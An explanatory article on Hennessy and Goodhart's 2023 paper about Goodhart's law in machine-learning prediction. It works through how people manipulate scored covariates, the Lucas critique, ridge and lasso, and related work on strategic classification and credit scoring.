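# Christopher Hennessy on Goodhart's law in machine learning under strategic manipulation

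## Who is Christopher Hennessy, and what problem did he and Goodhart take up?

Christopher A. Hennessy is a professor of finance at London Business School who works on corporate debt, investment and the interpretation of economic data. In 2023 he and the monetary economist Charles Goodhart published *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, a twelve-page theoretical paper on what happens to a machine-learning prediction model when people know that it scores them and can change, at a cost, the information it relies on. Lenders use such models to allocate consumer credit, and insurers use them to forecast payouts. When a lender grants loans by formula, applicants have a reason to improve their scores, which they can do without becoming more likely to repay.

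Hennessy came to the subject from corporate finance. According to his curriculum vitae, London Business School's *Christopher A. Hennessy*, he took his doctorate in economics at Princeton in 2001, taught at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley until 2008, and has been at London Business School since July 2008. Three of his papers won the Brattle Prize, for corporate finance papers in the *Journal of Finance*, in 2004, 2005 and 2007. In the last of them, he and Toni Whited used a structural model to estimate what it costs a firm to raise outside money. In this method, the economist specifies a firm's goals and constraints, computes how the firm would behave, and looks for the costs that make the computed behaviour match the observed behaviour. In their paper, Hennessy and Goodhart treat the people whom a machine-learning model scores in much the same way.

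### Goodhart's law

Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985 and taught at the London School of Economics before and after. His law began as a remark about money-supply statistics. Soon after he joined the Bank, it asked him whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the answer in 1970 was yes. The estimated relationship, which economists call a demand-for-money function, looked quite stable for both a narrow measure of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits.

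The Bank used this result as one argument for a change of policy. If the relationship held, and higher interest rates reduced the demand for money, then interest rates alone could control monetary growth. Britain could then drop the direct limits on bank lending that had applied more or less continuously since 1939, and it did so in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and Goodhart's function broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. He attributes the breakdown to the new regime's effect on banks, which now competed for large deposits and at times offered rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed.

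M1 stayed predictable through all this. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Many people know it in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

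Goodhart acknowledges that the evidence was thin. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. The oil shock and a property boom would have disturbed monetary relationships in those years anyway, and critics at the time blamed lax policy. Selection could also explain some of the decline, because central banks tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record, and a measure chosen that way will usually do somewhat worse afterwards by chance. But chance would only pull the chosen measure back towards the others, and Goodhart saw it do worse than them. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) cites a later comparison by Andersen across developed economies that is consistent with this. In each country, the targeted measure related to the wider economy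 differently from the untargeted ones.

### The Lucas critique

A year after the Sydney conference Robert Lucas, of the University of Chicago, published the theoretical argument that Goodhart's remark lacked. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, takes aim at the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. Such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

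where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a list of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To compare two policies, the economist feeds in two different paths for $x$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. Lucas objects that $\theta$ is no constant of nature. It summarizes how households and firms make decisions, and they decide partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do. A new policy therefore brings a new $\theta$.

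The standard case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when prices and wages are rising fast. A government that assumed this relationship would hold might accept permanently higher inflation to get permanently lower unemployment. But the curve described years when people did not expect inflation to stay high. Once they do expect it, workers ask for wages that keep up, firms set prices to match, and the extra jobs disappear while the inflation remains.

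Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well. His point was that a good forecasting record under one policy is no evidence about what will happen under another. Forecasters kept up their accuracy partly by patching: after a run of predictions that were too high, they lowered the equation's intercept by the average error. (Hennessy and Goodhart also arrive at an intercept correction, though they compute theirs before any errors have occurred.)

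Goodhart regards his law as containing the core of the Lucas critique, and the two do overlap. But Lucas reasons from how people make decisions to a conclusion about any change of policy, whether or not anyone has set a target. Goodhart generalized from a pattern in the data, and his pattern concerned relationships that someone was trying to use for control. He also says that the authorities adapt too. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. The statistician in the 2023 paper has no such motive and only wants accurate predictions. Although the paper has Goodhart's name in its title, its argument is mostly like Lucas's.

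### Hennessy's earlier work on inference

The paper with Goodhart is the only one of the 24 publications on Hennessy's curriculum vitae with machine learning in its title, but it continues his older interest in what a measurement means when the people being studied look ahead. Several of his earlier papers deal with natural experiments, which are events, such as a tax change, that affect firms more or less at random and so let economists estimate a policy's effect without running a trial.

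In *Beyond Random Assignment* (2020, online 2019), Hennessy and Strebulaev show that random assignment is not enough, because firms have already acted on the change they expected. Their 2015 draft gives an example. Firms with a discount rate of 5 percent expect one permanent change in a policy that affects their profits. It will come in about five years and is equally likely to be any size between 0 and 1. The average change is 0.5, which discounting for the wait reduces to 0.4, and firms invest accordingly. If the change turns out to be 0.3, the new policy is better for firms than the old one but less than they had invested for, so investment falls. An economist who records the fall concludes that the policy harms investment, when it actually encourages it. This error occurs for 40 percent of the possible changes.

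Hennessy and Gilles Chemla of Imperial College then asked what happens when the government intends to act on the results. Chemla and Hennessy (2020) argue in *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments* that evidence clean enough to guide policy stops being clean once people expect the government to use it. The 2016 working version, *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, describes a firm that would gain a great deal from looser pollution limits. The firm may hardly expand during a trial of looser limits if it suspects that the findings will lead to tighter ones.

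In *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy (2021) apply the objection to structural models, which Hennessy uses himself. Their example is the American corporate tax cut of 2017. Interest payments reduce a firm's tax bill, so firms that expect a lower tax rate have less reason to borrow. An economist who ignores this expectation attributes the low borrowing to fear of bankruptcy, and in the paper's calibrated example overstates the cost of bankruptcy eightfold. The remedy is to revise the estimate and the policy advice in turn until they are consistent with each other.

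In the two papers with Chemla, people react while the economist is still measuring them, and no single firm can affect the result. In the machine-learning paper, by contrast, the historical data are free of manipulation, the next group of people reacts, and each of them gains directly by improving his or her own score. This problem is simpler, and its timing is closer to that of the problem Lucas described.

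### Regression, ridge and lasso

Suppose a lender wants to predict what percentage of a loan an applicant will pay back. It has records of past borrowers, the training data. Each record holds the outcome (how much came back) and some measured characteristics, or covariates, such as the borrower's debt as a percentage of income and the number of months' income in savings. A linear regression turns these records into a formula, say

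predicted repayment = 90 − 0.4 × debt ratio + 2 × months of savings.

An applicant with a debt ratio of 50 and three months of savings gets 90 − 20 + 6 = 76. The coefficients are the intercept, 90, and the slopes, −0.4 and 2. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the training data.

With two covariates and ten thousand borrowers, this works well. But a lender that uses machine learning may have hundreds of covariates, sometimes more than it has borrowers, and least squares then starts to fit coincidences in the data. If the four past borrowers who applied after midnight from one particular town all happened to repay, that combination can get a large positive coefficient. The formula then fits past borrowers very well but predicts poorly for new applicants, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

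Penalized regression deals with this by making large coefficients expensive. Write $y_m$ for the repayment of past borrower $m$, $\hat y_m$ for the formula's prediction and $b_j$ for the slope on covariate $j$. The two common versions minimize

$$\text{ridge:}\quad \sum_m (y_m-\hat y_m)^2 + \lambda \sum_j b_j^2$$

$$\text{lasso:}\quad \sum_m (y_m-\hat y_m)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

The intercept is not penalized. Each version is also equivalent to ordinary least squares with a limit $t$ on the sum of the squared slopes (ridge) or the absolute slopes (lasso), where a higher $\lambda$ means a smaller $t$.

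Under the ridge penalty, cutting a slope from 2 to 1 lowers the sum of squares by 3, while cutting it from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. Ridge therefore shrinks large slopes strongly but small ones hardly at all, and nearly every covariate keeps some weight. Under lasso, both cuts lower the penalty by the same amount. Its effect doesn't weaken as a slope nears zero, so many slopes end at exactly zero, and the lender can drop those covariates from the formula.

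If $\lambda$ is too small, the formula overfits, and if it is too large, the formula loses real information about who repays. The textbook choice is the value that gives the smallest expected error on new cases, which accepts some systematic error in exchange for coefficients that depend less on the particular sample. In Bayesian terms, the ridge coefficients are the most probable ones for someone who believed beforehand that the true slopes follow a bell curve around zero, and a higher $\lambda$ corresponds to a firmer belief. Both interpretations assume that the covariates mean the same thing for new applicants as they did for old ones.

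### The case against naive prediction

An applicant with a debt ratio of 50 who learns the formula might move a balance into a relative's name the week before applying and report a ratio of 30. The prediction rises by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. Hennessy and Goodhart call this gap Goodhart bias. They call a model naive if the statistician fits it on unmanipulated data and applies it unchanged to people who know that it scores them.

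The slope of −0.4 correctly described how reported debt was related to repayment among past borrowers, who had no reason to alter their reports. The lender has since given people a reason. Testing the formula on past borrowers left out of the fitting would not reveal the problem, because they had no reason either. Lucas made the same point about forecasting records. Even ten million clean records would only make the estimate of the slope more precise, without changing the 8 points.

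The argument is narrower than Lucas's in one respect. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the link between true covariates and repayment is the same for past and future applicants, and that only the reports change. An applicant who actually pays off debt to get a loan changes the true covariate and so creates no Goodhart bias. The argument also doesn't show that the bias is large, since few people will shift the balance if doing so is more trouble than 8 points are worth.

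Hennessy and Goodhart present their paper as a formal version of a warning by John Kay, who wrote a major study of the stock market for the British government, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. In their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Kay and King say that big data makes people more tempted by an old mistake, which is to think that historical data alone lets them calculate the probabilities of future events. Janeway (2023) reads them as challenging the assumptions that lead economists to treat the future as measurable. Kay and King defend their position in SUERF (2023) with the example of the pandemic. Many people expected one sooner or later, but Kay and King think it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was, and that the rational answer to many such questions is "I don't know".

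This claim is much broader than the one Hennessy and Goodhart formalize, and their paper is somewhat at odds with it. They assume that the statistician knows the cost of manipulation, which lets her calculate how people will respond. Kay and King would presumably question how she could know this.

The other work they draw on fits more closely. In *Has machine learning rendered simple rules obsolete?*, Fernández-Villaverde (2021) argues that algorithms could not write better legal rules than the simple traditional ones. He names three barriers, each more serious than the one before: the amount of data required, the Lucas critique, and the difficulty of getting people to reveal information truthfully. Under the second, a change of policy makes earlier observations useless, but he allows an exception if the researcher has a structural model that specifies what people want and know explicitly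 enough to recompute their best response to the new rule. Hennessy and Goodhart pursue that exception. They do not try to overcome the third barrier. Their statistician predicts how dishonest people's reports will be and adjusts the coefficients to match.

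## How does the model work, and what does it show?

The game has a statistician and two groups of people, one past and one future. She wants to predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, for the future group. In both groups the same linear formula, plus random noise, links true covariates to outcomes. She has clean training data on the past group, but the future group gives her only reports. A person whose true value on covariate $j$ is $x_j$ can report $x_j + a_j$, where $a_j$ is the amount of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart have the players move in this order:

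1. The statistician fits a penalized regression to the clean data, which gives her an intercept $\hat b_0$ and slopes $\hat b_j$.
2. She posts a prediction formula with intercept $p_0$ and slopes $p_j$, which may differ from the fitted ones.
3. Each person in the future group reads the formula and chooses the manipulation that maximizes his or her predicted outcome minus the cost of manipulating.
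4. She applies the posted formula to the reports.

She commits before anyone responds, which makes her a Stackelberg leader in game-theory terms. She knows the cost of manipulation, which is the same for everyone.

A posted model is manipulation-proof if, for every possible set of true covariates,

$$p_0+\sum_j p_j\,(x_j+a_j)\;=\;\hat b_0+\sum_j \hat b_j\,x_j .$$

The left side is the posted formula applied to the reports, and the right side is the clean-data model applied to the truth. This definition allows any amount of lying, as long as the predictions match those the clean-data model would make from the true values. It also sets no standard for the clean-data model, so if that model predicts poorly, its manipulation-proof version will predict just as poorly.

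### How much people manipulate

In the main version of the model, shifting covariate $j$ by $a_j$ costs

$$\frac{c_j}{\gamma}\,|a_j|^{\gamma},\qquad c_j>0,\ \gamma>1,$$

in the same units as the prediction. The number $c_j$ sets how expensive manipulation is, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly each further unit gets more expensive. Only the absolute size of the shift matters: hiding 5 points of debt ratio costs the same for someone who starts at 20 as for someone who starts at 80.

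One more unit of manipulation raises the prediction by $|p_j|$ and costs $c_j|a_j|^{\gamma-1}$. A person keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at

$$|a_j|=\left(\frac{|p_j|}{c_j}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma-1}},$$

upward if the slope is positive and downward if it is negative. With quadratic costs ($\gamma=2$) this is simply the slope divided by $c_j$. The applicant who moved a debt ratio from 50 to 30 under a slope of −0.4 behaved as if $c$ were 0.02, since 0.4/0.02 = 20. The move gained 8 points of predicted repayment and cost the equivalent of 4.

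This expression contains neither the true covariate nor the intercept, so everyone shifts a given covariate by the same amount, and nobody responds to a change in the intercept.

### Goodhart bias in the naive model

Suppose the statistician posts the clean-data coefficients unchanged. Each prediction then exceeds the one she thinks she is making by $\sum_j \hat b_j a_j$. Putting in the optimal manipulation gives

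$$\text{Goodhart bias}=\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{c_j}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma-1}}|\hat b_j|^{\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}},\qquad\text{or}\quad \sum_j \frac{\hat b_j^2}{c_j}\ \text{ with quadratic costs.}$$

Each person spends $1/\gamma$ of this amount on manipulation, which is half of it in the quadratic case. (The first bit of manipulation is nearly free and the last bit costs as much as it gains.)

If two covariates have slopes 0.6 and −0.3, costs are quadratic and $c=1$, people raise the first covariate by 0.6 and lower the second by 0.3. Every prediction goes up by 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, and each person's cost is 0.225.

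People push every covariate in whichever direction helps them, so the contributions to the bias never cancel. A formula with a hundred covariates can therefore have a large bias even if no single covariate looks worth manipulating. At $c=1$, a hundred slopes of 0.1 produce a bias of one point.

The harm from this bias depends on how the lender uses the predictions. The bias is the same for everyone, so a lender that funds the thousand best applicants will pick the same thousand as before, but one that approves everyone above a fixed cutoff will approve too many.

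### The link to ridge and lasso

If costs are quadratic and the same for every covariate, the naive model's bias under ridge is $t/c$, where $t$ is the limit on the sum of squared slopes. A statistician who tightens the limit reduces the bias in proportion.

Lasso limits the sum of absolute slopes, and the corresponding result needs a stranger cost function. With $c=1$, as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the cost of a shift smaller than one unit tends to zero and the cost of a larger shift becomes prohibitive. Everyone then shifts every covariate in the formula by about one unit, however small its slope, and the bias tends to the sum of absolute slopes. In the example it would be 0.9. Hennessy and Goodhart state this for $c=1$, but any positive $c$ gives the same limit, since $(1/c)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$ tends to 1. The amount people spend on shifting their covariates tends to zero, so almost nothing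 is wasted even though the predictions are badly off.

The textbook penalty doesn't account for any of this. The error on people who manipulate also includes the square of the Goodhart bias, which is a reason to penalize more heavily.

In the published article, Hennessy and Goodhart say only that tighter limits are a "rough method" for mitigating the bias. In the abstract on their school's repository, they go further and describe quadratic costs as "micro-founding Ridge", meaning that the ridge penalty can be derived from how individuals behave. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows when that is right, using nearly the same model with quadratic costs. It applies the model to Medicare Advantage, in which the American government pays private insurers according to the diagnoses they report. For an official who cannot change the intercept, the best slopes are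 exactly those of ridge regression with a suitable penalty if all covariates are equally easy to manipulate. If some are easier to manipulate than others, the best formula shrinks their slopes more, which a single ridge penalty cannot do.

Ridge has the right form under equal costs and a fixed intercept, but it removes only part of the bias and loses some accuracy. Suppose the two covariates in the example are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The naive model's bias adds 0.45², or about 0.20, to the mean squared error. The best ridge penalty shrinks both slopes by 30 percent and reduces the added error to about 0.09. Roughly half of that is remaining bias, and the rest is accuracy lost because the slopes are now too small.

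### Correcting the intercept

The statistician can do better by leaving the slopes alone and lowering the intercept by the whole bias:

$$p_j=\hat b_j,\qquad p_0=\hat b_0-\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{c_j}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma-1}}|\hat b_j|^{\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}} .$$

In the example she lowers the intercept by 0.45, which returns every prediction to what it would have been without manipulation. This works because the bias is the same for everyone and because changing the intercept doesn't prompt any new manipulation.

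Hennessy and Goodhart guess this solution and verify that it is manipulation-proof. They don't show that it is the most accurate formula she could post, because their definition of equilibrium requires her to reproduce the clean-data predictions. Kaur and colleagues show this for quadratic costs. They let the decision maker choose any slopes and intercept to minimize squared error after manipulation, and the best choice is the ordinary least-squares slopes with the same intercept correction. The remaining error is the same as the best linear formula would have with the true covariates.

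People still manipulate because the slopes still make it worthwhile. Suppose someone's prediction from true covariates would be 10. The corrected formula gives her 9.55 if she reports honestly and 10 if she manipulates like everyone else, at a cost of 0.225. She is better off manipulating, but she would have received the same prediction without that cost if everyone had reported honestly. Hennessy and Goodhart call such manipulation "futile", which is true for the group but not for any one member.

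### Costs that depend on percentages

A firm with a billion pounds of revenue can hide an extra million in its accounts more easily than a firm with five million can. For cases like financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart therefore consider a cost that depends on the size of the manipulation relative to the true value:

$$\frac{c_j}{\gamma}\left|\frac{a_j}{x_j}\right|^{\gamma}x_j,\qquad x_j>0 .$$

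With quadratic costs, people change a covariate by the fraction $p_j/c_j$ of its true value. If $c=10$ and the slope is 3, everyone inflates the covariate by 30 percent, and the naive model behaves as though its slope were 3.9. The bias is 0.9 times the true covariate. Because it is larger for people with higher true values, changing the intercept cannot remove it.

Changing the slope can. A posted slope $p_j$ has the same effect on predictions as a slope of $p_j+p_j^2/c_j$ on the true covariate, so the statistician needs the $p_j$ that solves

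$$p_j+\frac{p_j^2}{c_j}=\hat b_j ,$$

and she leaves the intercept as it was. For $c=10$ this gives:

| Clean-data slope | Effective slope if she posts it unchanged | Slope she should post | Resulting change in the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.42 | up 24 percent |
| −2 | −1.6 | −2.76 | down 28 percent |
| −3 | −2.1 | no solution | – |

Hennessy and Goodhart describe the slopes as shifting "downward" because $p_j=\hat b_j-p_j^2/c_j$ is never above $\hat b_j$. This makes a positive slope smaller and a negative slope larger in magnitude. Each reported unit represents less than a true unit when people inflate a covariate that helps them, so it deserves less weight, and represents more when they understate a covariate that hurts them. In the second row of the table, for example, someone who reports debts of 72 really owes about 100.

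This gives a concrete reason for the statement in Hennessy and Goodhart's repository abstract that standard penalties are inappropriate when costs depend on percentages. Ridge and lasso pull slopes towards zero, which happens to be the right direction for the slope of 3 but is the wrong one for the slope of −2. If she posts −1.5, people understate the covariate by 15 percent and the effective slope is only about −1.28.

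The same mechanism explains why the last row has no solution. As the statistician posts a steeper negative slope, people understate the covariate by more. The effective slope steepens until it reaches −2.5, at a posted slope of −5. Beyond that, the added understatement outweighs the steeper posted slope, and the effective slope moves back towards zero. So if a covariate is a very strong warning sign in clean data (a slope below $-c/4$), no linear formula can recover the same information from manipulated reports.

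Clean slopes between −2.5 and 0 each have two solutions. Posting −7.24 also produces a clean slope of −2, but people then hide 72 percent of the covariate instead of 28 percent. The predictions are identical and people spend almost seven times as much, so the milder solution is clearly preferable. The paper notes that there may be several solutions or none, but gives no rule for choosing among them.

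Both corrections can also be read as forecasts. A lender that refits its regression after people have started manipulating should find a lower intercept if costs are absolute, and lower slopes if costs depend on percentages. With data from before and after, the lender could in principle tell which kind of cost its applicants face.

### A general algorithm

The two corrections above rely on cost functions simple enough to solve by hand. For other cases, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a procedure that uses the clean training data. The statistician takes a candidate set of coefficients, works out how each person in the data would have manipulated their covariates in response, and replaces the true covariates with these imputed reports. She then measures how well the candidate predicts the known outcomes from the imputed reports, adds the usual penalty, and repeats this for other candidates until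 she finds the best one. She has to know the cost function but does not need to observe any manipulation.

Because she recomputes people's response to every candidate, the procedure fits the exception that Fernández-Villaverde allows to the Lucas critique.

Hennessy and Goodhart check the procedure informally against their two cost functions. With absolute costs, the imputed manipulation adds the same constant to everyone's prediction. The unpenalized intercept absorbs that constant and the slopes don't change, so the procedure gives exactly the intercept correction, whatever the penalty.

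They say that with percentage costs the procedure leads back to the slope correction, but their equations support this only when there is no penalty. In the slope correction, the statistician penalizes the clean-data slopes and then converts them into posted ones, whereas the algorithm penalizes the posted slopes directly. Suppose there is one covariate with an unpenalized slope of 3, $c$ is 10, and the ridge penalty is strong enough to reduce the clean-data slope to 2.4. Converting 2.4 gives a posted slope of 2. With the same penalty, the algorithm gives a posted slope of about 2.16, which has the effect of a slope of 2.62 on the true covariate. The algorithm's answer is therefore not manipulation-proof in the paper's sense, although the difference is modest here and the statistician could remove it by penalizing the effective slopes instead.

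Unlike the formula, the algorithm can still give an answer when no exact solution exists, which is a practical advantage. For the clean slope of −3, an unpenalized search with this one covariate would settle on a posted slope of −5, which gives the closest attainable effect, −2.5.

### Who bears the cost

Once the statistician has corrected the intercept, manipulation no longer affects her accuracy, so she has no reason to discourage it. But the people she scores still bear the costs of manipulating. For ridge regression with equal absolute costs, Hennessy and Goodhart prove that a planner who minimizes a weighted sum of prediction error and manipulation costs would choose a heavier penalty than she does.

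Raising the penalty slightly above the level that minimizes prediction error has almost no effect on accuracy but immediately lowers manipulation costs. Suppose the most accurate slopes are 0.6 and −0.3, and the covariates are again uncorrelated with variance 1. Shrinking both slopes by 10 percent adds only 0.0045 to the mean squared error and cuts each person's manipulation cost from 0.225 to 0.182. The ridge formula that was best without an intercept correction would cut that cost to about 0.11, about half its level under the most accurate slopes.

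The proof assumes that prediction error is a convex function of the penalty, and it shows only that the planner's penalty should be heavier. How much heavier depends on the weight she gives to people's costs, and the paper does not estimate this.

Statisticians sometimes reduce these costs by accident. To make predictions more stable, they often average several models. In bagging, they fit the same kind of model to many random resamples of the data, and in ensemble estimation they combine different methods, such as ridge and lasso. With linear models, averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the coefficients.

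Take two models with slopes (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), quadratic absolute costs and $c=1$. Under either one alone, people shift a single covariate by 0.6 and spend 0.18. The average has slopes (0.3, 0.3). People then shift both covariates by 0.3 and spend 0.045 on each, or 0.09 in total. Costs halve because two small manipulations are cheaper than one large one. In general, for two models with equal sums of squared slopes, the saving is

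$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma c}\sum_j\left(\hat b_j-\tilde b_j\right)^2,\qquad \gamma=2,$$

where $\hat b_j$ and $\tilde b_j$ are the slopes of the two models. The more the models differ, the more people save.

Hennessy and Goodhart say the largest feasible reduction is a half, which occurs when the two models use entirely different covariates. That holds as long as the models never give the same covariate opposite signs, since opposite slopes would cancel and make the reduction larger. Ridge practically never produces two models with no covariates in common, but lasso often does when few covariates matter. Lasso often keeps one of two closely related covariates more or less by chance, and may keep the other in the next resample. In that case the averaged formula predicts about as well as either model alone, so the lender gives up almost nothing for the reduction.

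## Do the results hold when people differ and costs are unknown?

The results of Hennessy and Goodhart depend far more on everyone having the same manipulation cost than on the statistician knowing what it is.

Suppose everyone has the same cost of manipulation, but she has misjudged it. In the example with slopes of 0.6 and −0.3, manipulation raises every prediction by 0.45 when $c=1$. If she believes that $c=2$, she lowers the intercept by only 0.225, so all her predictions are 0.225 too high, though she still ranks applicants correctly. When the outcomes of the first group arrive, she will see an average error of about that size and can subtract it. The correction lasts because nobody's manipulation depends on the intercept. It is exactly right here, although Lucas objected to forecasters who patched their equations in this way. She still makes one round of bad predictions, which may be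 expensive for a lender whose loans run for years.

### What is lost when people differ

Suppose two applicants both face a slope of −0.4 on the debt ratio. One can easily move balances around ($c=0.02$) and hides 20 points of debt, while the other ($c=0.08$) hides 5. If both report a ratio of 30, their true ratios are 50 and 35, and their expected repayments differ by 6 points. Any formula based on the reported ratio gives them the same prediction. A formula that uses the ratio also can't be manipulation-proof, because two people with the same true ratio now get different predictions.

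Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a statistician should do in this case. They also observe that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis concerns manipulation that destroys no information once the statistician has accounted for it. In their own model there is one covariate, and the statistician wants to predict its true value $x$. She posts a slope $p$, and a person with gaming ability $g$ reports $x+pg$. (With quadratic costs, $g$ is $1/c$.) If gaming ability is unrelated to $x$ and she sets the best intercept for her slope, her mean squared error is

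$$(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+p^4\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term is what she loses by giving the covariate too little weight. The second is noise from differences in gaming ability, and it grows quickly with the slope. Hennessy and Goodhart's main model is the case where $\mathrm{Var}(g)=0$, so she can post the clean-data slope of 1 and make no error at all. With both variances equal to 1, the results are very different:

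| Posted slope | Mean squared error | Slope she would get by refitting on the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean data) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 (Nash) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0 (ignores the covariate) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row shows Hennessy and Goodhart's intercept correction when people differ. It removes the average manipulation, but in this example its predictions are no better than predicting the same number for everyone.

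A statistician who keeps refitting may settle at a slope of 0.68, the Nash model, where the posted slope is also the best fit to the reports it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that she should go lower, and they advise committing to underuse the data. Because 0.68 is the best fit, lowering the slope a little barely worsens the fit, but it reduces manipulation, which makes the reports more informative.

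Keeping to that commitment is hard. Once she has posted a slope of 0.59, the reports support a slope of 0.74, but if she switches to it, people will manipulate more again. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the Nash model as a prediction of what a competitive market would do, and the model's inaccuracy as a possible reason for government intervention. The gain from commitment is modest in this example, from 0.32 to 0.29, but they show that it can be very large when people with low true values are the best at gaming.

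Their conclusion depends on how people's ability to game relates to their true values. If the people with the best true values also find it easiest to raise their reports, the reports can still reveal the true ranking. If people with low true values game more, and differences in ability are small overall, the best slope can be steeper than the clean-data one, because gaming squeezes the reports together and a steeper slope compensates for this.

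*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the analysis to several covariates with privately known costs. It finds that the most accurate score gives some covariates too little weight, to deter manipulation, and others too much, so that the score is right on average. An intermediary, such as a credit bureau, produces the score, and the lender sees nothing else. This eases the commitment problem because the lender cannot reweight the individual covariates.

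Disclosure can serve the same purpose. In the model in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024), extra data costs the lender nothing, but borrowers with poor prospects manipulate more when they see the lender using more data. A lender whose data use is visible may therefore choose to limit it. If borrowers cannot see what the lender collects, it cannot credibly promise to limit its data use, so it collects everything.

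### Yes-or-no decisions

Computer scientists study a closely related problem, strategic classification, in which the applicant is either accepted or rejected. In two early papers, by Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and by Hardt and colleagues (2016), the statistician also moves first and knows the cost of manipulation, which is the same for everyone. Everyone manipulates under a continuous prediction because every extra point helps, but with a cutoff, only people who fall slightly short have a reason to, and they manipulate just enough to pass.

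Suppose a lender approves scores of 70 and above, approval is worth 8 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 1 per point. Everyone with a true score between 62 and 70 moves up to 70. If the lender raises the cutoff to 78, the people who pass are exactly those with true scores of at least 70. This is the counterpart of Hennessy and Goodhart's intercept correction, and it has the same drawback, because applicants with true scores between 70 and 78, who deserve approval, must now bear the cost of raising their scores to get it. Like the intercept correction, it also fails when costs differ between people. Someone who can raise a score at half the cost will climb up to 16 points, and so passes with a true score of 62.

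Hennessy and Goodhart note that Brückner and Scheffer consider only quadratic costs, while Hardt and colleagues require the cost of moving from $x_1$ to $x_2$ to have the form $\max\{0,\,g(x_2)-f(x_1)\}$. This form includes linear costs, as in the example, but excludes quadratic ones. It also makes the problem much simpler. However many covariates there are, a person can get accepted if $f(x_1)$ is high enough to reach the lowest-cost acceptable report, so the lender effectively chooses only one cutoff.

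Hennessy and Goodhart assume that each further unit of manipulation costs more than the last ($\gamma>1$). If costs were linear, a person who gained from the first unit would gain equally from every later one and never stop. The assumption lets them derive exact formulas for the bias and its link to ridge and lasso, which have no direct counterpart for accept-or-reject decisions.

### Hennessy's paper on credit scoring

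Hennessy and Andrea Gamba of Warwick Business School took up differences between people in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, a draft posted in February 2024. They replace the abstract prediction with a loan. The lender estimates the probability of repayment as $F(a+bx)$, where $b$ is not negative and $F$ is linear, logistic or normal. It then sets an interest rate at which it breaks even on average. Borrowers inflate $x$ to get a lower rate.

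Borrowers now differ in what they gain from manipulation, even if their costs are identical. Suppose the lender recovers half the loan after a default and the risk-free rate is zero. Raising the predicted repayment probability from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the break-even interest rate from 50 to 33 percent. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts the rate by less than 6 points. Weak borrowers therefore manipulate more than strong ones.

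Gamba and Hennessy first consider a lender that posts the coefficients estimated on clean data and later refits the model on the reports. The coefficients stay the same only if the true covariate has no predictive power ($b=0$), in which case the reports contain no information about default, however people manipulate them. If $b$ is positive, the intercept, the slope or both must fall.

But the slope can also rise, provided that the intercept falls. In their linear example with $a=0.5$, $b=0.25$, quadratic costs with $c=1$, and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1.8, the weakest borrower inflates $x$ by about 0.36 and the strongest by about 0.13. Reports therefore cover a range of only 1.57, so a one-point difference between reports represents a true difference of more than one point. Refitting makes the slope about 14 percent steeper and lowers the intercept to about 0.41. The refitted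 slope thus changes under absolute costs too, so a change in slope is not the test for percentage costs that Hennessy and Goodhart's results seemed to offer.

The draft's most surprising result concerns all-or-nothing manipulation. Each borrower can raise $x$ by a fixed amount $\delta$, at a personal cost that the lender cannot see. What hurts accuracy is that some borrowers do this and others don't. If everyone does, the lender can lower the intercept by $b\delta$ and recover the clean-data predictions exactly:

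$$F\big(a-b\delta+b(x+\delta)\big)=F(a+bx).$$

So a lender that commits in advance has two ways to make borrowers behave alike. When $b$ is small, it posts a slope below $b$, and few people manipulate. When $b$ is large, it may do better with a slope above $b$, which leads the remaining honest borrowers to manipulate too. The slope is then slightly wrong, but nearly all the reports are wrong by the same amount. If the clean slope already makes everyone manipulate, the lender can keep it and change only the intercept.

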